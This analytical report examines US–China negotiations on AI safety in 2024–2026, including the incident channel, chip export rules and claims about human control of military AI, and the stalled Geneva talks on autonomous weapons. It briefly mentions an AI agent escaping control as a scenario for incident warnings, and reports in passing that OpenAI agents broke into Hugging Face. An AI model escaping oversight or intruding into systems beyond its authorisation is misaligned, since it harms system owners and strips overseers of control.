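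In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The affirmation required little of either government, since the United States had already adopted the policy on its own in 2022, and the presidents did not provide for inspections or say how far a machine may influence a decision that a person formally makes.

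Xi accepted the Lima statement even though the dispute over chips was unresolved. Two weeks later Biden's administration tightened its export controls again. China has been less willing to separate security talks from Taiwan, which it claims as its territory. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to the island.

### The summits in Beijing and Washington

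President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The United States was also accusing China of theft at the time. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) described a memo in which Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Chinese entities were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

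Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September to prepare the next summit. Bessent's team proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. The AI talks took place within the regular trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks, but in New York the same negotiators handled both tariffs and AI, so they could easily have traded concessions on one for concessions on the other. However, they did not discuss American export controls on AI chips or chip-making equipment, according to a Reuters report cited in Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026).

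Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government afterwards published its own list of results. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprinted the American list, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) carried the Chinese one.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", next exchange "by November 2026" | "AI Dialogue", next exchange "in November 2026" |
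| Incidents | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |
| Tariffs | Recommendations for better treatment of $30 billion of goods each way | An arrangement to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and an extension of the trade truce |
| Coal | China to import at least 10 million tonnes in 2027 and again in 2028 | Not mentioned |
| Drugs | New Chinese controls and 21 arrests in China, with a request for more | Joint investigations and arrests in both countries |
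| Iran | Can never have a nuclear weapon | Should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons |

The two AI clauses are almost the same apart from the name they use for AI. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use his term, but the Chinese government kept "AI" throughout and listed no such agreement. This shows that one government may report an agreement that the other does not acknowledge, which matters more for the later claim about military AI than for a name that does not affect safety.

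Each government also chose results that would please its own public. The White House credited Trump with reviving the American coal industry just before announcing the coal sales. Beijing described the tariff cuts as reciprocal and the drug cases as joint police work, while the White House emphasised what China had done at American urging.

Neither text contains a promise to test, limit or delay an AI model. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that there was still no public information on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Bessent described a wider agenda in a speech on 10 November. Sputnik's *US, China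 Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command.

### The chip restrictions of November 2026

Advanced AI depends on specialised chips, and the most widely used are designed by the American company Nvidia. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 is less advanced than Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies still cannot buy. But a Chinese company could rent time on better chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore without importing any.

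On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule to restrict this remote access. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) set out its main terms:

- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power.
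- A data centre that already has the chips needs permission if it later starts providing that much power to such a company.
- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, although American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt.
- The restriction on remote access does not cover recommendation systems for online shops and social media.

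The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores roughly 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H200s. Companies train frontier models on many times that number. The rule does not ban all such access, because the Commerce Department will consider applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

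China's commerce ministry objected the next day and threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* in The Straits Times, Trump said he would ask Xi to do more for American farmers. In its account of the meeting, Beijing called for more coordination on AI safety and did not mention chips.

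### A claimed agreement on military AI

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had made an agreement about military AI. In his words, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. He later described the agreement as covering the launch of major operations. These versions differ in scope. An air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles without human approval would break a rule about all military decisions, but might not break one about launching major operations.

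VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported both Bessent's claim and the Chinese account, in which Xi said only that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Xi's remark is compatible with Bessent's claim, but it does not mention weapons or military decisions.

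Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference the same day, and told Fox News that both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". These remarks support Bessent's general point that the leaders discussed limits on AI, but they do not confirm what he said about military decisions. Frudd (2026) noted in *Bessent* that the White House had not answered a request for comment by publication.

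Bessent had no obvious reason to invent the agreement, and China already supports human control of weapons at the United Nations. But without an agreed text, neither government can hold the other to anything specific. The Lima statement covers only nuclear weapons, but it is stronger evidence of a shared position because both governments published it. Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement on nuclear risk reduction and other subjects, so the leaders were willing to put some security matters in writing.

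### Whether AI safety depended on the other subjects

Washington and Beijing are used to making agreement on one subject conditional on another. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, China agreed to act against the export of chemicals used to make fentanyl, which has killed many thousands of Americans, and the United States halved a 20 per cent tariff it had imposed over the drug. China also suspended new export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for cars, electronics and weapons, and the United States suspended a rule extending its export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* listed the American concessions as in return for the Chinese ones, while AFP's *Fentanyl, beans and Ukraine* (2025) reported that Beijing described its suspension of port fees and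 other countermeasures as following American action.

The subjects of the 2026 meetings can be compared with that deal.

| Subject | What the governments discussed or did in 2026 | Known condition |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Cuts on $30 billion of goods each way | Equal cuts by the other side |
| Farm goods | Market access and Chinese purchases | Part of the Busan exchange |
| Coal | Chinese imports in 2027 and 2028 | None published |
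| Fentanyl | Chinese controls and arrests | American tariff cut in 2025 |
| Rare earths | American complaints about shortages | American suspension of an export rule in 2025 |
| Advanced chips | Tighter American controls, with some H200 sales | A licence and a share of the revenue |
| Military contacts | A memorandum on crisis communication | China has tied contacts to arms sales to Taiwan |
| AI safety | A dialogue and an incident channel | None published |

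The published texts do not make the AI dialogue conditional on tariffs, coal or drug controls, or vice versa. The same leaders dealt with all of these in the same week, but timing alone is weak evidence that they were linked. Each side already had enough to offer the other on trade, so neither needed AI safety to complete a bargain.

The chip rule provides a better test. If China had made its cooperation on AI safety conditional on access to chips, it would have had good reason to suspend that cooperation after 16 November. It threatened countermeasures, but three days later Xi asked for more coordination on AI risks. Officers from the two countries also met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). No American official is known to have offered better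 chips in return for safety commitments, and the conditions on H200 sales concern licences and money.

A weakness of this test is that the governments had agreed only to talk and to warn each other, so China would have put little pressure on Washington by suspending the arrangement. If China had promised to let American experts evaluate its models, it would have had something more valuable to withhold. The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting also describe no separate session of the dialogue that both governments had scheduled for November, so it is too early to say how well the agreement works.

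AI safety may depend more loosely on the rest of the relationship. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report, suggested that Xi was friendly in Shenzhen partly because he hoped Trump would hold back further export controls. His support for AI cooperation may have served the same purpose. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027. If the tariff war resumes, the AI dialogue could easily stop, even though no clause connects the two.

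China's policy on military contacts shows how this could happen. In the summer of 2026, Beijing held up a visit by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, because of a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan. This was tactical linkage, with China using access to its officials as leverage over arms sales. By November the two militaries were meeting regularly again, but their memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished. The South China Morning Post attributed the slow progress to disagreements within the American administration.

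### Reasons to keep safety separate from chips

The United States and the Soviet Union kept arms control apart from much of their rivalry. Clifford Kupchan, chairman of the consultancy Eurasia Group, recommended the same approach for the United States and China at a forum in Beijing in July 2026, saying their leaders should "decide what's just too important" and protect it from other disputes (The Korea Times, *Why US and China are struggling to reach a consensus*, 2026). He was speaking about the relationship in general, but the argument applies well to AI incidents. A government wants to be warned about an AI agent that has escaped control even during a dispute over chips, and the warning is most valuable when relations are bad.

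Each government also has reasons to avoid this exchange. American officials justify the chip controls as protection against China's military, and offering to lift them in return for a promise about testing would weaken that argument. China would have to admit that it needs American chips while its leaders are telling companies to do without them. A bargain might also fail for lack of trust, since the United States could not take back chips it had delivered, while China could stop cooperating on safety at any time.

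There is still a case for linking the two subjects, because computing power largely determines how quickly a country can train more capable models, and a country that supplies chips can require the buyer to use them safely. The Biden administration tried something similar with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which offered large numbers of advanced chips to foreign buyers that accepted certain safety and security measures. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reported that the rule reserved this access for "responsible foreign entities and destinations", which did not include China. The United States never enforced the rule, and the Trump administration formally repealed it on 16 November 2026, in the same document that restricted remote access.

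### Domestic pressures in the United States

Trump opposes international control of AI. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", and after the Washington summit he said the country would not be "putting on brakes", as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A channel between two governments fits this position better than an international regulator would, because each government stays in charge of its own companies. Trump told Fox News that he could accept "reasonable" rules if they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. His objections therefore limit what he will sign with China but do not rule out every agreement.

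His administration was divided over chips. In November, Bessent complained that Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department was taking too long to restrict sales of some Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press. The Commerce Department normally writes the export rules it publishes, but it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written this one. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took that unusual statement as a sign of a split between agencies.

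Bessent was negotiating on AI safety with China while pressing for tighter chip controls at home. He and others who wanted the controls could get them without giving up the dialogue. Trump wanted to avoid a quarrel before his trip. When reporters asked about the divisions on 16 November, he said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* cited American media reports that he had postponed tougher limits. This suggests that he linked the timing of chip controls to the success of the summit as a whole, of which AI safety was a small part.

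Chip companies have a more direct interest in exports than in AI safety talks. When Biden's Diffusion Rule came out, Nvidia argued that it would do nothing for American security, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, warned that it would discourage the use of American technology. Trump's decision to drop the rule and permit H200 sales was in the industry's interest, but the November rule shows the limits of the industry's influence. Days before its release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid allegations concerning a suspected Chinese spy, although the company had said its board had no reason to believe that national or company secrets were compromised. His departure may have weakened resistance to the rule, but the timing cannot prove it, because officials had been working on remote access for much longer.

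Congress could force the president to restrict chips further. The Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it clearer authority. It then issued the November rule without waiting for the bill to become law. Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections that month, and Democrats promised to press for stricter chip controls when the new Congress met in January. A law banning chip sales would make Congress a real veto player, since Trump could no longer offer chips to China.

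Members of Congress have also pushed for stronger AI safety measures. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment in military uses of AI, but Congress had passed neither by late November. Representative Yassamin Ansari, also a Democrat, wanted a pause in advanced AI development. The new dialogue does not need congressional approval, so no vote has shown whether most members support cooperation with China on AI.

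American voters are more cautious about AI than Trump's speeches suggest. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. But high energy prices were a more immediate problem before the midterms, and Trump asked Xi to increase production of refined oil. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that after the elections, a deal on farm exports could help Trump in the agricultural states where his party had suffered. Voters can see the benefit of soybean and coal sales much sooner than that of a warning system that may never be used.

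### China's domestic priorities

China's leaders want AI to raise productivity as the population ages and the economy grows more slowly. The government's "AI Plus" policy, announced in August 2025, aims for more than 70 per cent of target sectors to use new AI devices and agents by 2027. Strict limits on AI development would conflict with this goal, but a dialogue about AI incidents would not.

The Chinese government also wants to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. American controls hurt Chinese AI companies in the short term, but they help domestic chip makers such as Huawei by keeping out a stronger competitor. AFP reported in October 2025 that Nvidia was selling no chips in China, partly because of Beijing's own bans. A year later, Bessent attributed a "paucity of orders" for the H200 to China's efforts to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed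 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If Beijing is discouraging companies from buying the chips they are allowed to buy, it has less reason to offer safety concessions to get them. It would still gain from access to Blackwell chips, which are much better than anything Huawei can make in large numbers.

Political control is the third domestic concern, and it shapes what Chinese officials mean by safety. Since 2023, companies that offer AI services to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values", and many must pass a security assessment first. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024 under the direction of the internet regulator, is broader. It separates risks that come from the technology itself, such as unreliable models and poor data, from those that arise when people use it, including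 cyberattacks, help with weapons, and the use of false information to disturb social order.

The committee published a second version of the framework in September 2025, with more on loss of human control and on AI that spreads knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is non-binding guidance for companies, but it shows that Chinese regulators share some of the concerns that Western governments expressed at Bletchley Park and Seoul. Xi is repeating domestic policy when he tells Trump that AI must stay under human control.

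The framework also suggests where agreement would be difficult. The United States could accept warnings about weapons or escaped AI agents, but no American administration could accept a safety standard that treated political dissent as a risk. Foreign inspection would be awkward for Beijing because it might reveal how Chinese companies censor their models. The two governments avoid both problems by exchanging only warnings and good practice.

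### The fear of falling behind

Many of the same choices follow from rivalry between the two countries. Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead", and Trump said "whoever wins SI wins". A government that believes this will accept warnings about accidents, which do not slow its own companies, and refuse limits that might slow them. It will also restrict its rival's access to chips while it talks about safety. The United States has done this, and China has kept building its own industry while asking Washington to lift the restrictions.

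Relative power explains the continuity in American policy towards China better than party politics does. Biden and Trump have different supporters and opposed views on regulation, and the change of government reversed American policy at the Paris summit. But both presidents restricted China's access to the most advanced chips, and both agreed to talks with China on AI risk. Biden's administration also reported an understanding with Xi on human control over nuclear weapons, and Trump's reported one on human control over military decisions, though Bessent is the only source for the second. Relative power may also explain why China kept talking, since a country that is behind has a reason to learn how the leading country tests and controls its models.

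Chinese commentators also attributed American interest in talks to rivalry. Asia Times (2026) reported that in July 2026 Chinese state media said Washington wanted a dialogue because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and cited new Chinese AI partnerships with 28 countries. Bessent, by contrast, said that the United States was ahead and that Chinese models were the danger. He even said that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models, although OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Both accounts served to reassure domestic audiences, so neither is good evidence of why the governments agreed to talk.

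Rivalry explains the details less well. The United States first allowed H200 sales and then restricted remote access, but its lead did not change enough between December 2025 and November 2026 to account for both decisions. Nvidia's interests, the quarrel between Bessent and Lutnick, and Trump's wish for a friendly summit explain more of this sequence. In China, the preference for domestic chips serves both growth and strategic independence, and the available evidence is not enough to separate the two motives.

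## Talks on autonomous weapons and military AI

While Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, delegates in Geneva were arguing over whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. According to Bessent, the two presidents agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, but the American delegation in Geneva resisted binding rules on the subject. Russia went further and held up the whole conference over a complaint about the European Union and other observers, making a regional quarrel a condition for going ahead.

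### The convention and its expert group

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and Ukraine. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, and they have not banned a new type of weapon since blinding lasers in 1995. Not every autonomous weapon relies on AI, but AI can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain, as *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) points out.

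The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and later set up a group of government experts. In December 2021 dozens of countries wanted a ban. Russia, the United States and others objected, and the group continued without a concrete goal, according to News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", in a mandate quoted by SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. The instrument could be a treaty or a text with no legal force, so opponents of a treaty could take part without conceding anything.

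The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report the following week to a committee preparing for the November conference, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The experts had agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. They also agreed that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons, that complying with it requires human control and judgment, and that people remain responsible for the results.

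The group had spent years trying to arrive at the description. On the last day, according to another United Nations transcript, the chair explained that it applies to a weapon according to what the weapon can do, whatever its makers designed it for. Under this reading, a weapon may fall outside the description if soldiers send it against a particular formation they have identified, but it falls inside if they give it a class of targets, such as tanks, and it selects which ones to attack.

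Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes to widely supported passages, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The final version also leaves out ethics, the design and development of weapons, and the need for them to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Norway regretted losing a requirement that a person authorise major changes to a weapon's mission or targets.

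Turkey, which exports armed drones, was unusually open about its industrial interests. It said it could join the consensus only because the report left open the form of any future instrument. It also put on record that nothing in the report should affect legitimate industrial activity or require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. These conditions concerned only the text, so they were not issue linkage.

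### The November 2026 conference

Russia used linkage at the preparatory meeting in September, agreeing to confirm the rules of procedure only if observers kept to their areas of expertise and made no accusations against member states. Its delegate said the confirmation would otherwise be void. The observers include the European Union, the Red Cross and campaign groups. In the United Nations transcript, the delegate complained about their conduct in 2022 and 2023, the first two years of the full-scale war in Ukraine, but did not mention the war.

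The September arrangement applied only to that meeting. When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia objected to observers taking part in the debate and blocked the agenda. Infobae's *Rusia bloqueó una iniciativa de la ONU* (2026) reported that Russia accused the EU of irresponsible behaviour. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Whatever its motive, Russia was using tactical linkage by making work on weapons depend on who could speak.

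The dispute took up time that the conference needed for other business. Diplomats said it led to the cancellation of some formal meetings, the Greek news site InfoCom reported. The parties also never reviewed how well states were applying the existing protocols.

Delegates then bargained over the mandate for further work on autonomous weapons, partly behind closed doors. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the changes in the text. He works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so his judgments are partisan, but the sequence is detailed:

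- Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.
- By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording.
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly codify existing law.
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and no longer said whether it would be binding.
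- By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The parties adopted the last version. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement because a treaty remained possible. The mandate goes a little further than the 2023 one because the experts must now write an instrument, not just list its elements, though they must still do so by consensus.

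Løvold heard in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind, and Løvold described this as a two-level game. The claim resembles the claims of domestic constraint that Putnam warned negotiators about, because the other delegations could not check it. Even if it was true, it is not evidence of a domestic veto player, since the Russian government could have sent new instructions that night.

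### What eight governments wanted

Governments at these talks rarely cite a war or an arms manufacturer as their reason for opposing a treaty. Most of the motives in the last column of the table come from reporters, campaigners or analysts, or are inferred from a country's military situation.

| State | Position in 2026 | Interest it cited | Inferred motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A five-year process towards a non-binding text | Time to clarify how existing law applies | Freedom to develop its own weapons |
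| Russia | No new restrictions | "Legitimate defense interests"; accusations by observers | Arms industry; scrutiny of its war in Ukraine |
| China | New rules by consensus | Balance between security and humanitarian concerns; regional differences | Keeping its options open |
| India | Further discussion under the convention | Different "security realities"; freedom to do research | Rivalry with Pakistan and China |
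| Pakistan | A binding treaty | Weapons used against it in 2025 | India's stronger conventional forces |
| Israel | Further discussion under the convention | None in the September debate | Arms industry and current wars |
| Ukraine | Supported or could accept a protocol | None in the September debate | Need for drones; support from European allies |
| Austria | A binding protocol, as soon as possible | Human control; clear and uniform law | Few weapons of this kind to give up |

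Russia gave the fullest defence of the weapons themselves. Its delegate said in September that they had big advantages and could reduce the harm of war. He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. Ukraine has more reason than almost any country to fear Russian autonomous weapons, but it also needs drones to compensate for a shortage of soldiers. In 2023 its digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, described fully autonomous attack drones as a logical next step. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, Ukraine nevertheless supported a protocol in November 2026, or was at least prepared to accept one.

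India and Pakistan took opposite sides. India's ambassador asked for rules that recognised states' different security situations without hindering research or stigmatising new technology. He did not name Pakistan or China, although analysts usually mention both. Pakistan has demanded a ban for more than a decade, so the fighting of 2025, which its defence minister described to the Security Council, gave it a vivid example to cite but did not create its position.

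China's position is less clear. It told the September meeting that it supported new rules for emerging technologies, but it abstained when the General Assembly called for negotiations in October. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations called this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". In earlier papers, China had defined unacceptable weapons so narrowly that few militaries would want them. One criterion was that nobody could switch the weapon off once it had started.

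Austria argued from principle, warning that without common rules each state would interpret the law in its own way. It is also militarily neutral and has no large autonomous weapons programme to protect, so it would lose little from a ban. In Germany, domestic politics produced a commitment that had little effect in Geneva. The coalition that took office in December 2021 had promised to work for a binding ban, but Germany's ambassador still had to accept the empty compromise reached that month. By September 2026, under a different coalition, Germany was asking only for a "meaningful instrument".

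American opposition to a treaty has outlasted changes of government. In December 2021 President Biden's delegation preferred a non-binding text, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported, and Trump's delegation wanted the same in 2026. The two presidents disagreed about most other AI rules, so the military lead that both wanted to keep explains this better than party politics does. Stern attributed both the American and Russian positions to large arms industries, but neither government gave that reason.

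### Latin American and Caribbean declarations

Latin American and Caribbean governments organised their support for a treaty through meetings outside Geneva. In February 2023 Costa Rica, which abolished its army in the 1940s, hosted a regional conference in Belén, where more than 30 states called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty with both prohibitions and regulations. Spain and Portugal joined a similar call the following month at the Ibero-American summit in Santo Domingo. In September 2023 the members of the Caribbean Community adopted their own declaration in Trinidad and Tobago.

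Latin American and Caribbean countries have different concerns from states preparing for war with a neighbour. In 1967 they signed the first treaty to make an inhabited region free of nuclear weapons, and many of their diplomats regard disarmament as a regional tradition. Caribbean governments, several of which face well-armed criminal gangs, also worried that autonomous weapons would reach armed groups. The UN human rights office gave a similar warning before the 2026 conference, saying that criminal organisations could increasingly obtain autonomous weapons that target people unless states banned them.

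None of the three declarations made a treaty depend on aid, trade or access to technology. The governments framed the danger in regional terms, which helped them act together. Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among the seven countries that proposed immediate negotiations in 2026, along with Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand.

Argentina departed from the regional position after a change of government. It had helped write a proposal for a binding protocol in 2022, but it abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution after Javier Milei became president in December 2023 and moved the country closer to the United States. Argentina's military position had hardly changed in between, so the new government is the most likely reason for the shift.

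African governments have also campaigned as a group. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of expert talks in March 2026, partly because a group of African countries joined. By September, Algeria was speaking for all the African parties in favour of negotiations.

### Votes in the General Assembly

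In 2023, Austria took the subject to the General Assembly, where opponents have no veto. The table shows the votes in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, which includes every member state.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

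Support has remained high while the texts have become more demanding. In 2023 states asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and in 2024 they arranged two days of consultations in New York. In 2025 they urged the expert group to finish its work with a view to negotiations, and in 2026 they called for negotiations.

The United States changed its vote after Trump returned to office. The stronger wording may have contributed, but most other governments that had voted for the earlier texts accepted it. The change fits the new administration's hostility to UN work on AI, which also led it to vote against the scientific panel. Domestic politics explains why Washington stopped supporting the resolutions better than it explains its older refusal to accept a treaty. Israel, which had abstained in 2023, also voted against in 2025 and 2026. It had the same prime minister throughout,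 so it may have been following Washington.

Russia has voted against the resolution every year. India voted against it in 2023 and abstained in 2024, and still argues that work outside the convention would create parallel sets of rules. Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states also abstained in 2024. Ukraine is at war with Russia and the others border one of the two countries, so all six had reason to be cautious about limiting weapons they might need.

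### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of voluntary summits on military AI in general, including its use in intelligence and planning. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, supported a call to use the technology responsibly. Israel attended but did not sign, and the hosts had not invited Russia.

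About 60 governments, again including the United States, supported a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024. China took part but refused to sign. The text asked states to keep human control over decisions about using nuclear weapons, a principle Xi affirmed with Biden in Lima two months later. This suggests that China objected less to that principle than to the rest of the text or to the forum, which American allies had organised.

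At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China refused. Some delegates said uncertainty about relations between the United States and its European allies had made governments reluctant to commit.

The United States refused to sign the declaration in A Coruña after Biden's government had supported the first two, a reversal that matches the change in its vote at the UN. China reversed its position between The Hague and Seoul without a change of leader. Ukraine signed although it was at war, probably because a declaration on responsible use leaves a country free to use its weapons.

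### How consensus strengthens a regional complaint

The same few states opposed strict rules in all these forums, but their opposition had different effects because the voting rules differed. The General Assembly adopted a resolution by 163 votes to five. In A Coruña, the 35 countries that supported the declaration published it without the others. In Geneva, Russia alone stopped the conference from adopting an agenda.

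A regional complaint therefore gives a state more leverage under a consensus rule. The General Assembly could vote without settling Russia's quarrel with the EU, but in Geneva the other 127 parties had to deal with it before they could begin. Russia could use a dispute that concerned few other countries to delay a decision that a large majority wanted, without having to persuade any other state that the complaint mattered.

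Supporters of a treaty had little to offer Russia, which wanted no new rules and would have been content with a failed conference. The majority could only keep weakening the text, and did so several times in one night. The United States also benefited, because it could let Russia make the most visible objections. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, said that advocacy groups blamed the obstruction largely on Russia.

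The consensus rule has a benefit that the Assembly and the summits cannot match, because it draws in states that would probably not attend talks where they could be outvoted on their own weapons. The report of September 2026 has little substance, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all accepted its description of autonomous weapons and its statement that human control and judgment are necessary. The new mandate keeps these states in the talks, but it also lets each of them reject every draft until 2028.

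### Whether to negotiate elsewhere

Løvold concluded that states serious about rules would have to look outside the convention. Campaigners have argued this since at least 2021, citing the treaties that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In both cases, willing governments negotiated on their own after talks under the convention disappointed them. The Arms Trade Treaty is a closer precedent for using the General Assembly. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked that treaty at a consensus conference in March 2013, and within a week its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3.

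Opponents of a separate process reply that the states with the weapons would stay away. Singapore told the September meeting that a treaty would hardly be effective if countries with significant capabilities did not join. South Korea and Japan also wanted the major powers included. The record of earlier arms treaties partly supports them. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the mine ban. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty under President Obama, but Trump disowned the signature in 2019. However, a state that first holds back may join later, as China did in 2020 after abstaining in the vote on the Arms Trade Treaty.

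The mine ban also shows that regional threats can lead members to leave a treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland decided to leave it because of the danger from Russia, and Ukraine moved to suspend its obligations. Four of those five states, and Ukraine, had abstained in a vote on autonomous weapons the year before. An autonomous weapons treaty without Russia would require them to give up weapons that Russia could keep, so they might not join, or might leave when they felt most threatened.

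Even so, a treaty among willing states would bind countries that buy such weapons as well as those that make them, and it would stop holdouts from weakening the text in advance. It could also make exports harder and give national courts a clear standard. These benefits depend on how many states join, and the 163 votes in October are a poor guide to that number. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate on the expert group's text. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks elsewhere, because competing forums would deepen divisions. Negotiating elsewhere could therefore lose some of the treaty's supporters as well as its opponents.

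Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention as another route. If a majority of the parties agree, this article requires the UN to call a conference on additional protocols and invite every state, so Russia could not prevent the conference from meeting. But the conference must adopt protocols in the same manner as the convention. States adopted the convention by consensus in 1980, so Russia could still claim a veto over any new protocol.

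## The nuclear non-proliferation and test ban treaties

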